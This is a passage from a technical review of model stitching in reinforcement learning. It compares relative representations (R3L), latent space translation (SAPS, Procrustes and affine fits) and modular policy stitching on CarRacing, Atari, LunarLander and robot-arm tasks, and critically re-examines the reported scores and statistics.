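That plan trains fewer agents than the experiment that produced the scores. Ricciardi and colleagues appear to have taken their encoders from agents that learned the standard task, and their controllers for the other tasks from agents that drove on green grass. This requires seven kinds of agent and 22 hours of training for one seed of each. The 13-hour plan would also need encoders trained on one unusual task to work with controllers for another, which is harder. The 13 hours cover only the four agents, not the driver that must be trained before a drive can be replayed and the first R3L agent can start.

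The figure of 39 hours holds only if all twelve stitched agents are adequate replacements for trained ones. Five or six of them, depending on which four pairings are trained directly, would involve the far camera or the slow task, where stitching lost much of the return. An experimenter might still have to train those agents.

### Pong, Boxing and Breakout

For the Atari games, Ricciardi and colleagues changed only the background, which was plain, green or red. The agents trained for 10 million steps. In Pong, the score is the difference in points between the agent and its opponent and runs from −21 to 21. Boxing scores run from −100 to 100, where 100 means the agent won without taking a hit. In Breakout, where the agent uses a bat and ball to knock out bricks, 200 to 300 is a good score.

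The next table gives the range of mean scores over the three backgrounds. For the stitched agents, it covers all nine combinations of backgrounds.

| Game | Intact, ordinary | Intact, R3L | Stitched, naive | Stitched, R3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 to 21 | −21 to −20 | −7 to 8 |
| Boxing | 95 to 96 | 88 to 95 | −38 to −18 | 11 to 66 |
| Breakout | 132 to 298 | 77 to 146 | 7 to 15 | 14 to 71 |

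Pong shows the sharpest fall. Intact R3L agents won almost every point, while stitched ones averaged close to a draw. Yet few of the stitched runs can have been close to a draw. When scores lie between −21 and 21 and have a mean of m, their standard deviation can be at most

√( (21 − m)(21 + m) ),

and it reaches this limit only if every score is 21 or −21. For a plain encoder with a plain controller, the mean was 0 and the standard deviation 20, close to the limit of 21. Most results must therefore have been near one extreme or the other. If every result had been a complete win or a complete loss, the means of −7 to 8 would correspond to winning between one third and about two thirds of the time.

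As in CarRacing, changing the background had little effect beyond that of changing the seed. In Pong, combinations with the same background averaged about 0, and those with mixed backgrounds averaged about 2. Changing the seed alone was enough to make many combinations fail.

In Boxing, the result depended more on the controller than on the encoder. Controllers from the plain background scored 62 to 66 with all three groups of encoders, while those from the green background scored only 11 to 42. The green-background agents had averaged 93 before stitching, so an intact agent's score is a poor guide to how well its controller will work with another encoder. Each average covers only four controllers, so one or two that transfer badly could account for much of the difference.

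Breakout was difficult for R3L even before stitching. Relative representations lowered the intact agents' mean from 298 to 146 on the plain background and from 262 to 77 on green, but only from 132 to 119 on red. Ricciardi and colleagues attribute the loss to the visual complexity of the many bricks. They also observed that the Breakout agents learned more slowly, so longer training might have recovered part of the loss. The ball may also have too little influence on the similarities between whole frames, because it covers very few pixels.

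Stitching lowered the Breakout scores further in every combination. The best combination, a plain encoder with a plain controller from another seed, averaged 71, about half the intact R3L agent's score and a quarter of the ordinary agent's. Several combinations scored below 20, hardly better than naive stitching.

Ricciardi and colleagues attribute the gap between the Atari games and CarRacing to the precision the games demand. Slight noise in the latent vector can cause a slightly wrong action, which can be enough to lose an Atari game. In CarRacing, a car that drifts a little can steer back at the next step. This fits the general pattern and would explain why approximately matching representations are good enough for driving.

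The explanation is less convincing for Pong. A missed ball gives the opponent only one of the 21 points needed to win, so occasional small mistakes should produce intermediate scores, but the stitched agents mostly won or lost by wide margins. A consistent error, such as a bat that always stops slightly too high, would fit these results better. To distinguish between occasional and consistent errors, an experimenter could add random noise to an intact agent's latent vectors, matched in size to the mismatch in a stitched agent, and see whether the scores split in the same way.

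## Translating between agents that were never trained to be compatible

R3L only works with agents trained on relative representations, and that training weakened some of them even before stitching. In a 2025 paper, Ricciardi and colleagues stitch ordinary agents instead, using a method called Semantic Alignment for Policy Stitching (SAPS). To combine one agent's encoder with another's controller, SAPS fits a map from the first agent's latent space to the second's. The map converts the encoder's output into the coordinates the controller learned to use, so neither network needs retraining. Fitting the map requires paired anchors, which the team made as in R3L. A more flexible map can join latent spaces that have less in common, so what the result shows about the two agents depends on the kind of map used.

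### Fitting a rotation

Let xᵢ be encoder A's vector for anchor i, and yᵢ encoder B's vector for the paired anchor. An orthogonal fit looks for the rotation or reflection R and the shift b that minimise

Σ ‖yᵢ − (Rxᵢ + b)‖².

For any R, the best shift places the mean of the mapped vectors on the mean of B's vectors. Subtracting each set's mean from its vectors therefore removes b from the problem. For the centred vectors, each term expands to

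‖yᵢ‖² + ‖xᵢ‖² − 2 yᵢᵀRxᵢ.

Only the last term depends on R, because R preserves lengths. The task is now to maximise the sum of yᵢᵀRxᵢ, which equals trace(RM), where M = Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes M as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries sⱼ that are never negative. Substituting this gives

trace(RM) = trace(VᵀRU S) = Σ sⱼzⱼⱼ,

where zⱼⱼ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀRU. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives

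R = VUᵀ.

Statisticians call this Procrustes analysis. It takes one decomposition and no iterative training.

A least-squares affine fit drops the requirement that the matrix preserve lengths. On the centred vectors, its solution is

W = (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ)(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

In a latent space with d dimensions, W has d² free parameters and a rotation has d(d − 1)/2. The extra freedom lets W stretch and shear the space, but it also makes overfitting easier. With d + 1 anchors, an affine map can normally match every pair exactly, even if the two sets of vectors are unrelated. A close fit to the anchors is therefore evidence of shared structure only if the map also works on other states.

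### Undoing an uneven stretch

Encoder C, from the earlier two-dimensional example, encodes the same information as encoder A but doubles the first coordinate. Suppose we want to connect C to A's controller using four anchors. A places them at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), while C places them at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

The matrix M then has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. U and V are both the identity, so the best rotation changes nothing. The state that A places at (3, 4) reaches the controller as (6, 4), and a controller that steers by the first number would steer twice as hard as it should. For the affine fit, Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, so W has 4/8 and 2/2 on its diagonal. W halves the first coordinate and so maps (6, 4) to exactly (3, 4).

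Rescaling the coordinates before the fit complicates this contrast. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, on which SAPS builds, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the anchors, fit the map, and then restore the target's scale. This removes C's stretch before the rotation is computed, but it doesn't remove a stretch along a diagonal. If an encoder D doubles distances along the direction (1, 1), both of its coordinates have the same spread, so rescaling them separately can't correct the distortion.

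| Map to A's coordinates | Encoder C (first axis doubled) | Encoder D (diagonal doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 4) | (6.5, 7.5) |
| Rotation | (6, 4) | (6.5, 7.5) |
| Rescaling, then rotation | (3, 4) | (4.1, 4.7) |
| Affine fit | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

An "orthogonal" fit with rescaling can also undo the reordering and positive rescaling of coordinates that a ReLU network can cancel by itself. Uneven rescaling changes relative representations, so SAPS may work in some cases where R3L fails.

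### Which maps suit trained networks

Maiorca and colleagues compared several maps between latent spaces by joining pretrained image and text encoders to linear classifiers trained with other encoders. They fitted the affine map by gradient descent, a linear map without a shift by least squares, and the orthogonal map by Procrustes analysis. They used about as many anchors as latent dimensions, and padded the smaller space with zeros when the dimensions differed. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

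| Dataset | Intact | Naive | Relative | Affine | Linear | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 categories) | 95 | 16 | 80 | 92 | 88 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 categories) | 76 | 7 | 30 | 68 | 62 | 71 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96 | 15 | 50 | 94 | 89 | 91 |
| TREC (questions) | 87 | 20 | 36 | 82 | 74 | 79 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 78 | 7 | 16 | 66 | 62 | 66 |

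Every fitted map beat relative representations on these datasets, often by a wide margin. The orthogonal map did about as well as the affine one, so Maiorca and colleagues concluded that the encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal transformation. Because they rescaled the coordinates first, the encoders may also differ in how much each coordinate is stretched.

The gap between the affine and linear columns must come from the fitting procedure. Once both sets of anchors are centred, the best shift is zero, so the two columns describe the same family of maps. Least squares probably fitted noise in the anchors, while gradient descent stopped before fitting it. If a least-squares map fails, experimenters should therefore try a more constrained fit before concluding that the spaces are incompatible.

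Another check replaced the least-squares matrix with an orthogonal one derived from it. If the networks differ by a rotation, this should barely reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 62 to 64 percent, but it fell from 89 to 81 percent on MNIST and from 74 to 57 percent on TREC. So the conclusion that the relation is mostly orthogonal holds better for some datasets than for others.

Autoencoders are a closer parallel to policies, since their encoder and decoder train together from scratch. Maiorca and colleagues trained two autoencoders per dataset from different seeds, each with 500 latent dimensions, and used 1,000 anchors to fit each map between their latent spaces. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between translated and target vectors was 0.96 with the affine map, 0.94 with the orthogonal map and 0.30 without a map. The affine map also reconstructed images slightly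 better on three of the four datasets. They concluded that these latent spaces differ by more than an orthogonal transformation, although the affine map's advantage was small.

Stitched accuracy also depends on how informative the encoder is. On a dataset of news articles with pictures, some image classifiers did better on translated text encodings than on the image encodings they were trained on. A high score after stitching can therefore come from a better encoder as well as from a good match.

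A disadvantage of direct translation is that every pair of networks needs its own map. Maiorca describes a compromise that computes the similarities to encoder A's anchors and then reconstructs a vector in B's coordinates from B's anchors. If Â_B is the matrix of B's anchor vectors scaled to length one, the reconstruction is

ŷ = Â_B⁺ r_A(x),

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse. Each network again needs only its own anchors, and its classifier needs no relative training. Nearly identical anchors make the inversion unstable, so Maiorca discards anchors that resemble one another and averages reconstructions from several of the remaining subsets. On CIFAR-100, this gave 62 percent accuracy against 82 for the intact networks.

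The reconstruction recovers a vector's direction but not its length. Losing the length has little effect on many classifiers, because their top label usually stays the same when the whole vector is scaled. A controller that sets a motor's force could be more sensitive, because doubling its input may double the force.

### Which map SAPS uses

The SAPS paper does not make clear whether its results come from an orthogonal or a general affine fit. Its abstract mentions "an affine or orthogonal transform". In the method section, Ricciardi and colleagues write the map as Rx + b, call it affine and say they obtain it by SVD, following Maiorca and colleagues. In that earlier work, SVD produces orthogonal matrices and gradient descent produces the affine map. An orthogonal fit is more likely, since a rotation followed by a shift is also affine, but SVD can also solve an unconstrained least-squares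 problem.

If the map is orthogonal and the coordinates were not rescaled, a successful stitch suggests that both agents place states at similar distances from one another. A stitch that uses a general affine map can succeed even when the agents arrange the states quite differently, so it suggests only that they hold the same information in linearly related forms. The SAPS scores safely support only this weaker claim.

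### CarRacing

Ricciardi and colleagues cut the networks at the same layer as in R3L and tested the same combinations of appearance and task. They report 120 stitching tests for the 24 combinations, or five per combination, with each test run on ten tracks. The paper also gives 30 as the number of tests per combination, but that is the number for each group of encoders. The table gives the mean returns with SAPS.

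| Controller trained on | Green encoder | Red encoder | Blue encoder | Far-camera encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 822 | 859 | 839 | 714 |
| Red | 786 | 807 | 808 | 712 |
| Blue | 829 | 809 | 814 | 727 |
| Slow | 764 | 824 | 746 | 762 |
| Scrambled | 846 | 838 | 832 | 738 |
| No idle | 781 | 853 | 808 | 626 |

All but one of the means lie between 710 and 860. SAPS averages 819 over the nine combinations of green, red and blue, compared with about 792 for R3L and 845 for the intact ordinary agents. It therefore loses about 3 percent of the return when the seed changes, whether or not the colour also changes.

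Without the idle command, R3L scored higher than SAPS with three of the four encoders: 824 against 781 with green, 828 against 808 with blue, and 673 against 626 with the far camera. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 50 to 91 for the two methods, so they don't establish that R3L is better at this task. They do contradict the paper's general statement that SAPS surpasses existing methods. SAPS's advantage of about 27 points on the colour combinations is also modest for five tests per cell, although it was ahead in eight of the nine combinations.

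The difference is clearer with the far camera, where SAPS raised the mean with the three colour controllers from about 575 to 718. Part of R3L's loss with this camera therefore came from the method, not from missing information in the view. The stitched agents still scored well below the 872 that intact far-camera agents achieved, so a linear map between the two views leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected. The table again includes no controllers from far-camera agents.

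### Why R3L failed at the slow task

R3L may have scored low on the slow task because its encoders captured speed too imprecisely or because relative training produced weak controllers. The SAPS results test the first explanation, because its encoders were also trained on ordinary driving. When joined to slow-task controllers from ordinary agents, they averaged between 746 and 824, and the far-camera encoder did as well as the others, with 762. Encoders that had never been trained on the slow task therefore retained most of the information it requires, in a form that a linear map could pass on.

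The intact agents point to relative training as the main cause. Averaged over the four encoders, stitching lowered the score by about the same amount with both kinds of agent:

| | Intact | Stitched | Lost in stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents, SAPS | 996 | 774 | 222 |
| Relative agents, R3L | 624 | 403 | 221 |

R3L's stitched agents scored 371 points lower than SAPS's, but its intact agents already scored 372 points lower. The two gaps match so closely partly by luck, since the stitched scores vary widely. A loss of 221 points is also a larger share of R3L's intact score of 624 than of SAPS's 996. Still, the similar gaps indicate that R3L's failure on this task comes largely from its training and not from incompatible representations.

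A loss of 222 points is still large, and it qualifies the paper's claim that SAPS consistently performs about as well as end-to-end agents. On the slow task, the stitched agents' standard deviations ranged from 131 to 319, compared with 6 for the intact agents. Some stitched runs probably came close to the intact score while others failed badly. The map may have been least accurate near the speed limit, where a small error in reading the speed loses the agent 100 points.

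Neither experiment explains why relative training hurts on this task. Ordinary agents may record speed partly in the length of the latent vector, which cosine similarity discards and a rotation preserves. Training ordinary slow-task agents on latent vectors scaled to length one would test this without anchors.

### LunarLander

LunarLander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform, was much harder for SAPS. Ricciardi and colleagues varied the background (white or red) and the gravity (−10 or −3 in the game's units). Intact agents at normal gravity scored 221 on white and 192 on red. All the encoders in the stitching test came from agents trained at normal gravity.

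| Encoder | Method | White controller | Red controller | Low-gravity controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Naive | −413 | −390 | −276 |
| White | SAPS | 19 | 8 | −242 |
| Red | Naive | −444 | −403 | −271 |
| Red | SAPS | 52 | 33 | −204 |

At normal gravity, SAPS improved on naive stitching by roughly 400 to 500 points but remained far below the intact agents. Changing the background did not lower scores further. A white encoder joined to a white controller from another seed scored only 19, so the difference between seeds was enough to cause most of the loss.

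Ricciardi and colleagues attribute the low averages mainly to some models that performed very badly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the standard deviations at normal gravity are between 44 and 61. If these deviations describe the spread between runs, at most about one run in eight can have reached 200 in any of these four combinations, whatever the distribution, so nearly all the stitched agents must have scored well below the intact ones.

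The team also suggests that a small mismatch in the latent vector can send the craft off course and make it crash. The anchors may contribute to this because, as in CarRacing, a skilled agent's recordings may contain few of the states from which a stitched agent must recover. Ricciardi and colleagues assume that a trained agent's observations cover the latent space reasonably well, but note that more exploration could help.

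With the low-gravity controller, SAPS gained only 34 points over naive stitching with the white encoder and 67 with the red. Changing gravity alters how the craft moves after each command, so the encoder processes speeds and trajectories that were rare in its training. The change also limits the choice of anchors, because replaying the same commands under different gravity would not produce matching positions. An experimenter can still pass the same recorded frames through both encoders when the background is the same. The paper omits the intact low-gravity agent's score, so we can't tell from its results how much of the failure comes from stitching.

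### How similar the matched frames are

Ricciardi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between representations of matching frames. For both CarRacing and LunarLander, they report means between 0.92 and 0.99 with SAPS or R3L, and between 0.23 and 0.30 without alignment. In a three-dimensional projection of the CarRacing vectors, green and red frames formed separate groups before the map was applied and mixed thoroughly afterward. In LunarLander, high similarity was evidently not enough to produce high returns.

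The paper reports R3L figures for LunarLander but also says that the team could not train R3L agents there, and it does not specify where the figures came from. The team could have computed relative representations from ordinary encoders after training, in which case the figures don't measure agents trained with R3L. The figures might also come from R3L agents whose training failed.

Similarities this high are also hard to interpret without a comparison between mismatched frames. Two lists of anchor similarities can point in nearly the same direction because all their entries are positive. For example, (0.6, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.6) rank the anchors in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.92. The SAPS map has a related problem because its shift moves every vector towards the target agent's mean. If that mean is large compared with the differences between states, even mismatched frames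 will look alike.

### Maps between predictive image models

A test on pairs left out of the fit, with the mean removed, avoids both problems. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on networks they call world models, meaning models that learn to predict their environment. The networks learned to predict the latent vectors of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, and took no actions. The researchers trained separate networks on different views of the same scenes, used paired views to fit a linear map between the networks' vectors, and measured R², the share of the variation in one network's vectors that the map could predict from the other's.

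R² was 0.89 for photographs of toys taken from directions 160 degrees apart, and 0.85 for the front and rear cameras of a car, whose views barely overlap. Driving recordings contain many similar consecutive frames, so part of the second result may reflect the weather or the type of road, especially if frames from one drive appear in both the fitting and the test data.

Shuffling the pixels of the toy photographs lowered R² to 0.62. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but a linear map still explained most of the variation after the shuffling had destroyed the shapes. Some of the original match must therefore come from simpler properties, such as overall brightness. The ImageNet results are also inconsistent. For networks trained on differently altered versions of the same photographs, R² is 0.87 in one table and 0.49 in another.

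The paper attributes the match to the training objective, reasoning that a network that predicts perfectly will still do so after an invertible linear change of coordinates, provided its predictor compensates. But the same is true of any invertible nonlinear change, so the argument doesn't explain why a linear map should be enough to translate between two networks. Other objectives also produced good matches. On the toy photographs, MoCo v3, which learns by telling images apart, reached an R² of 0.99, higher than the predictive networks.

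Zhang and colleagues expect linear translation to fail when the networks learn different features of the scene, when their coordinates differ nonlinearly, or when the fitted matrix shrinks some directions almost to zero, so that inverting it magnifies small errors. The first problem is more likely between agents trained on different tasks, because each can ignore what its own task doesn't reward. The team leaves to future work whether the match holds when agents control their own cameras and influence the scene.

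## Recombining task and robot modules on a manipulator arm

In the driving and landing experiments, every agent controlled the same body. In *Policy Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023) exchanged parts between policies that had learned to push or pick up objects with different versions of a robot arm. These policies receive the arm's joint angles and the positions and speeds of objects instead of images.

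### Keeping the arm out of the encoder

Because the measurements of the arm and the object are separate, an experimenter can send them to different parts of the network. Jian and colleagues call their encoder the task module. It receives the object's position, orientation and velocities, together with the goal position. The controller, which they call the robot module, receives the encoder's output and the joint angles:

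action = controller(encoder(task state), joint angles).

This arrangement removes the need to decide which postures of two arms count as the same state, because the encoder's input does not depend on posture. A cube in a given place has the same coordinates whichever arm is reaching for it.

It also means the controller must compute the direction from the hand to the cube, because the encoder has no information about where the hand is. The controller does this using the joint angles and whatever information the latent vector contains about the cube's position. If an encoder from another policy represents that position slightly wrongly, the hand goes to the wrong place.

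Jian and colleagues acknowledge that the split doesn't completely separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the robot, because the two modules still train together.

The policies learn by soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). An "actor" network chooses the actions, and a "critic" network estimates how much reward will follow from an action. SAC maximises the sum over time of the expected value of

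rₜ + α H(π(· | sₜ)),

where rₜ is the reward and H is the entropy of the policy π in state sₜ. The entropy is higher the more evenly the policy spreads its choices over the possible actions, and α sets how much this counts. The bonus for randomness encourages the agent to explore. SAC can also learn from stored past experience, unlike the PPO algorithm behind the R3L agents.

Jian and colleagues split the critic in the same way as the policy:

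value = critic controller(critic encoder(task state), joint angles, action).

Stitching two agents exchanges parts of both the actor and the critic. A trained agent can act without its critic, so the stitched critic matters only if training continues afterwards.

The agents received a sparse reward, which depends only on whether the object has reached the goal. Early in training the object rarely gets there, so the agents have little to learn from. Jian and colleagues therefore used hindsight experience replay, which stores a second copy of each attempt with the goal replaced by a place the object reached later in the episode. A failed push can then serve as an example of success.

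### Choosing 128 anchors

Jian and colleagues convert the encoder's 128-number output to a relative representation with 128 anchors. All the encoders take the same kind of measurements, so they can use the same anchors without the paired recordings that R3L needed. A normalisation layer before the cosine similarity reduces the effect of shifts in the latent space.

To find the anchors, the team trained an ordinary policy in each of the two source environments and recorded the task states it encountered. They pooled these states and applied k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. The recorded state nearest each of the 128 centres became an anchor.

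Jian and colleagues used clustering because, they say, the original method relied on labelled data to supply anchors. But Moschella and colleagues mostly drew anchors at random, which requires no labels, and Jian and colleagues report no comparison with random anchors. Clustering spreads the anchors over the space of task states, but the method needs anchors whose latent vectors point in different directions. Two cube positions far apart on the table could still have similar latent vectors. The clusters also depend on units. If velocities vary over a wider numerical range than positions, they will dominate the grouping unless they are rescaled, and the paper mentions no rescaling.

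Jian and colleagues train two ordinary policies to find the anchors and then two modular policies to supply the parts, so one stitched agent takes four training runs, while training it directly would take one. Stitching saves time only when the same anchors and modules are used for many combinations, and a module trained earlier with other anchors can't be combined with them.

### Three versions of one arm

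The simulated experiments use a modified version of *panda-gym*, a set of robot tasks by Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues (2021). The robot is the Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The three bodies are the complete arm, the arm with its third joint locked, and the arm with its fifth joint locked.

This is a modest change because the links, the gripper and the remaining six joints stay the same. Placing a hand at a chosen position and angle generally takes six joints, so the complete Panda has one more than it needs. *Policy Stitching* opens with the example of exchanging parts between a three-joint and a five-joint arm, but its experiments don't test arms that differ this much.

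The type of command the agent uses could make the change smaller still. In the original panda-gym, the agent's commands specify how far the hand should move in each direction, and the simulator works out the joint movements. Gallouédec and colleagues left direct control of the joints to future work. Jian and colleagues don't specify which type of command they used. If they kept the original one, the simulator would handle much of the difference between the bodies, so the controller would have less to learn about each arm.

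There are five tasks. In three, the arm pushes a cube to a goal on a standard table, a slippery table or rough ground with small rocks. In the other two, it picks up a cube or a stick and moves it to a goal.

### Eight combinations without further training

Jian and colleagues tested eight stitched combinations, E1 to E8. They describe E1 to E3 as easier because the new pairings are closer to those the modules trained in, and E4 to E8 as drastically different in both task and robot. Most of that difference must come from the tasks, since the robots differ only in which joint, if any, is locked.

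The "unaligned" agents in the table have the same two modules but exchange raw latent vectors, which is naive stitching. The "plain" agents recombine halves of ordinary networks that receive all the measurements at the first layer. An attempt succeeds if the agent completes the task within a fixed number of steps, and the touching rate is the share of attempts in which the arm touches the object. All figures are percentages.

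| | Success, aligned | Success, unaligned | Success, plain | Touching, aligned | Touching, unaligned | Touching, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 26.9 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| E2 | 24.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 17.9 |
| E3 | 16.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| E4 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 9.0 | 95.4 | 88.7 | 1.6 |
| E5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| E6 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 0.1 |
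| E7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 41.8 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| E8 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 0.0 |

With alignment, the agents succeeded in 2.1 to 26.9 percent of attempts. In the three easier combinations they averaged 22.6 percent, against 9.3 percent without alignment. In the five harder ones they averaged 6.8 percent, slightly below the 7.4 percent without alignment. The unaligned agents did better in three of these (E4, E5 and E6), but by at most three points, which is too little to show that alignment does harm. An earlier method by Devin and colleagues (2017), which uses a narrow latent space for the same purpose, succeeded in 3 to 12 percent of attempts.

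Some of these successes are luck. In E1 and E3 the plain agents never touched the object and still succeeded in 6.5 and 8.4 percent of attempts, because the object sometimes starts close enough to the goal. In panda-gym's pushing task, the start and the goal are random points in a square with sides of L = 30 cm, and the object has to be within d = 5 cm of the goal. The probability that two random points in the square are that close is

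πd²/L² − 8d³/(3L³) + d⁴/(2L⁴),

or about 7.5 percent. In E7 and E8 the plain agents again touched nothing and scored about 3 percent. Those are probably picking tasks, where the goal can be well above the table and a lucky start is rarer.

The aligned agents gained 20 points over the plain ones in E1, 15 in E2 and 8 in E3. The unaligned agents gained 7 points in E1 and nothing in E2 or E3. Naive stitching therefore did little better than leaving the cube alone in two of the three easier cases, while alignment helped in both. In E5 and E6 the aligned agents did no better than the plain ones, and in E7 and E8 they were only about two points ahead.

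Even the best result is low for an arm that should be able to do the task. Gallouédec and colleagues trained agents on the original panda-gym tasks with DDPG, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and reached 100 percent success at pushing and about 50 percent at picking and placing. The comparison is rough because Jian and colleagues changed the tasks. Their table of stitched scores also leaves out the intact source policies, so the exact loss from stitching is unknown, but it must be large if those policies were anywhere near as good as Gallouédec's agents.

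The reported uncertainty also leaves out variation between training runs. Jian and colleagues repeated each test of 200 attempts five times and give the standard deviation between the repeats, which is 3.6 points for the aligned agent in E1. Random starts and goals alone would produce a spread of about 3 points. The standard deviation therefore reflects how precisely they measured these particular agents, and training the same modules from other seeds could have changed the scores by more.

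### Why the harder combinations fail

A low score in E4 to E8 may have a cause other than mismatched latent spaces. Jian and colleagues give the example of an encoder trained on picking with the complete arm and a controller trained on pushing with another arm. In panda-gym's pushing tasks, the gripper stays closed. If it also stayed closed in the modified tasks, the controller never learned to grasp and couldn't pick up a cube even with a perfect latent vector.

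Pushing and picking require different movements, and training can store those movements in the controller as easily as in the encoder, even though the division into a task module and a robot module suggests that the controller holds general knowledge of how to move the arm. A combination can therefore fail because the controller never learned the movements for the task or because the two latent spaces are incompatible. To find out which problem dominates, an experimenter could join an encoder and a controller that had both learned picking with the same arm, but from different seeds. If that combination worked, the latent spaces would be compatible and the missing skill would explain the failures. The paper reports no test that changes only the seed, and its eight combinations mix changes of task and body.

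Jian and colleagues consider the touching rate more informative than the success rate in the harder cases, since an arm must touch an object before it can move it. They report notably higher touching rates with alignment in E4 to E8, but unaligned agents had higher rates in E1, E3, E6 and E8. In E6, the unaligned agent touched the object in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 56 percent for the aligned agent. The average touching rate was 45 percent with alignment and 42 percent without.

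Across all eight combinations, nearly all of the improvement in touching came from splitting the network into modules. On average, the plain agents touched the object in about 3 percent of attempts, the unaligned modular agents in 59 percent and the aligned ones in 61 percent. An arm sweeping across a small area will often hit the cube without accurate information about its position, so touching is weak evidence that the encoder passed that information on. The arm's behaviour after contact is stronger evidence. Jian and colleagues observed that the aligned agents usually tried to push the object towards the goal, while the unaligned ones did not do so consistently. That fits the higher success rates in E1 to E3, although the team described this behaviour from videos and did not count how often it occurred.

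### Fine-tuning the stitched agents

The team also continued training after stitching. Each agent first collected experience for 10 epochs, or 350,000 steps, and then trained on the new combination with SAC. Over three seeds, the aligned agents reached the highest or a comparable success rate in all eight combinations. In E2 and E4, the other agents levelled off at clearly lower rates. In E1, E4, E5 and E7, the aligned agents learned faster at the start.

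Before the extra training in E4, the unaligned agent had scored slightly higher than the aligned one, and E5 was similar. Success immediately after stitching was therefore a poor predictor of how quickly an agent would improve. A latent vector in familiar coordinates may be a better starting point for learning even when the first movements fail. The stitched critic may also help, since it scores the actions the agent learns from.

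Fine-tuning can change every weight in both modules, so the final scores are weak evidence about whether the modules were compatible beforehand. They also don't show how much time stitching saves, because no baseline agent learns the new combination from scratch.

### A physical arm

In physical tests, Jian and colleagues used a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, and created a second body by locking its fifth joint. The two tasks were pushing a cube that slid easily (friction coefficient 0.16) and pushing a cylinder with sandpaper on its base (0.72). A camera located printed markers on the object and at the goal, so the policy still received positions instead of images.

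In simulation, the team trained one policy to push the cylinder with the complete arm and another to push the cube with the locked arm. They joined the cube policy's encoder to the cylinder policy's controller and ran the combined policy on the real robot. Both original policies had learned to push, so the controller already had the basic skill.

The next table gives the results of 20 trials at each stage, in percent.

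| | Aligned | Unaligned | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching, no further training | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Success, no further training | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Success after fine-tuning in simulation | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| Success after further training on the real arm | 90 | 60 | 55 |

Before any further training, the aligned agent succeeded in 8 of 20 trials and the unaligned agent in none. If the two agents were equally good, a gap this large would occur about once in 300 such comparisons (Fisher's exact test). This result is the clearest evidence in the paper that alignment lets one policy's controller use another's encoder. The unaligned arm reached the cube in 15 trials but never brought it to the goal, so contact alone is again a poor measure of task success.

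The 40 percent is higher than any of the simulated scores, which is odd because a real robot adds difficulties. The combination was mild, and the object and goal may also have been placed differently in the two experiments. The unaligned agent scored zero, below the 7.5 percent expected from lucky starts in panda-gym. This could mean the cube always started well away from the goal, but with only 20 trials it could also be chance.

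After 50 epochs of fine-tuning in simulation, the aligned agent succeeded in about 90 percent of simulated attempts and the other two in about 70 percent. All three did worse on the real arm. Six more epochs of training there took five hours and raised their success rates to 90, 60 and 55 percent.

The aligned agent's advantage is less certain at these stages. Equally good agents would show a gap like 15 successes to 10 about one time in five, and one like 18 to 12 about one time in fifteen. Even the plain agent, which at first couldn't touch the cube, eventually succeeded more than half the time, so the extra training must account for much of the final performance.

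### How closely the latent spaces match

To see what alignment changes, Jian and colleagues trained separate agents on a simpler task, reaching a target with the hand. They trained agents with four seeds, and also with each of the three versions of the Panda. They projected the latent vectors onto the two directions of greatest variation and coloured each point by the region its target was in.

Without alignment, the plots for different seeds looked like rotated or mirrored copies of one another, as did the plots for the three bodies. Jian and colleagues call this relation almost isometric, meaning that mapping one arrangement onto another changes the distances between points very little. With relative representations, the plots nearly coincided. If the underlying spaces are almost isometric, cosine similarity is a suitable choice.

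Jian and colleagues note that plots like these can mislead. The projection's axes are computed separately for each network, so small differences between two sets of vectors can produce plots that look rotated. In one case, four aligned networks had very similar latent vectors in three dimensions but appeared rotated after projection to two. Networks with only three latent numbers could be plotted without projection, and the unaligned ones still appeared rotated. The team did not fit a rotation and measure the remaining error, as in Procrustes analysis, so "almost isometric" remains a judgement by eye.

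The resemblance also seems to depend on how well the agents learned. Some networks with three latent numbers got stuck at a success rate of about 90 percent, and their latent spaces typically differed from those of networks that reached nearly 100 percent. Moschella and colleagues saw the same pattern among their citation-graph classifiers.

For a numerical comparison, Jian and colleagues passed the same task states through two encoders, E₁ and E₂, and computed the average cosine distance,

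1 − cos(E₁(s), E₂(s)),

where E₁(s) and E₂(s) are relative representations for the aligned networks and raw latent vectors for the others. The table gives the averages for three sizes of latent space.

| Latent dimensions | Seeds, aligned | Seeds, unaligned | Bodies, aligned | Bodies, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
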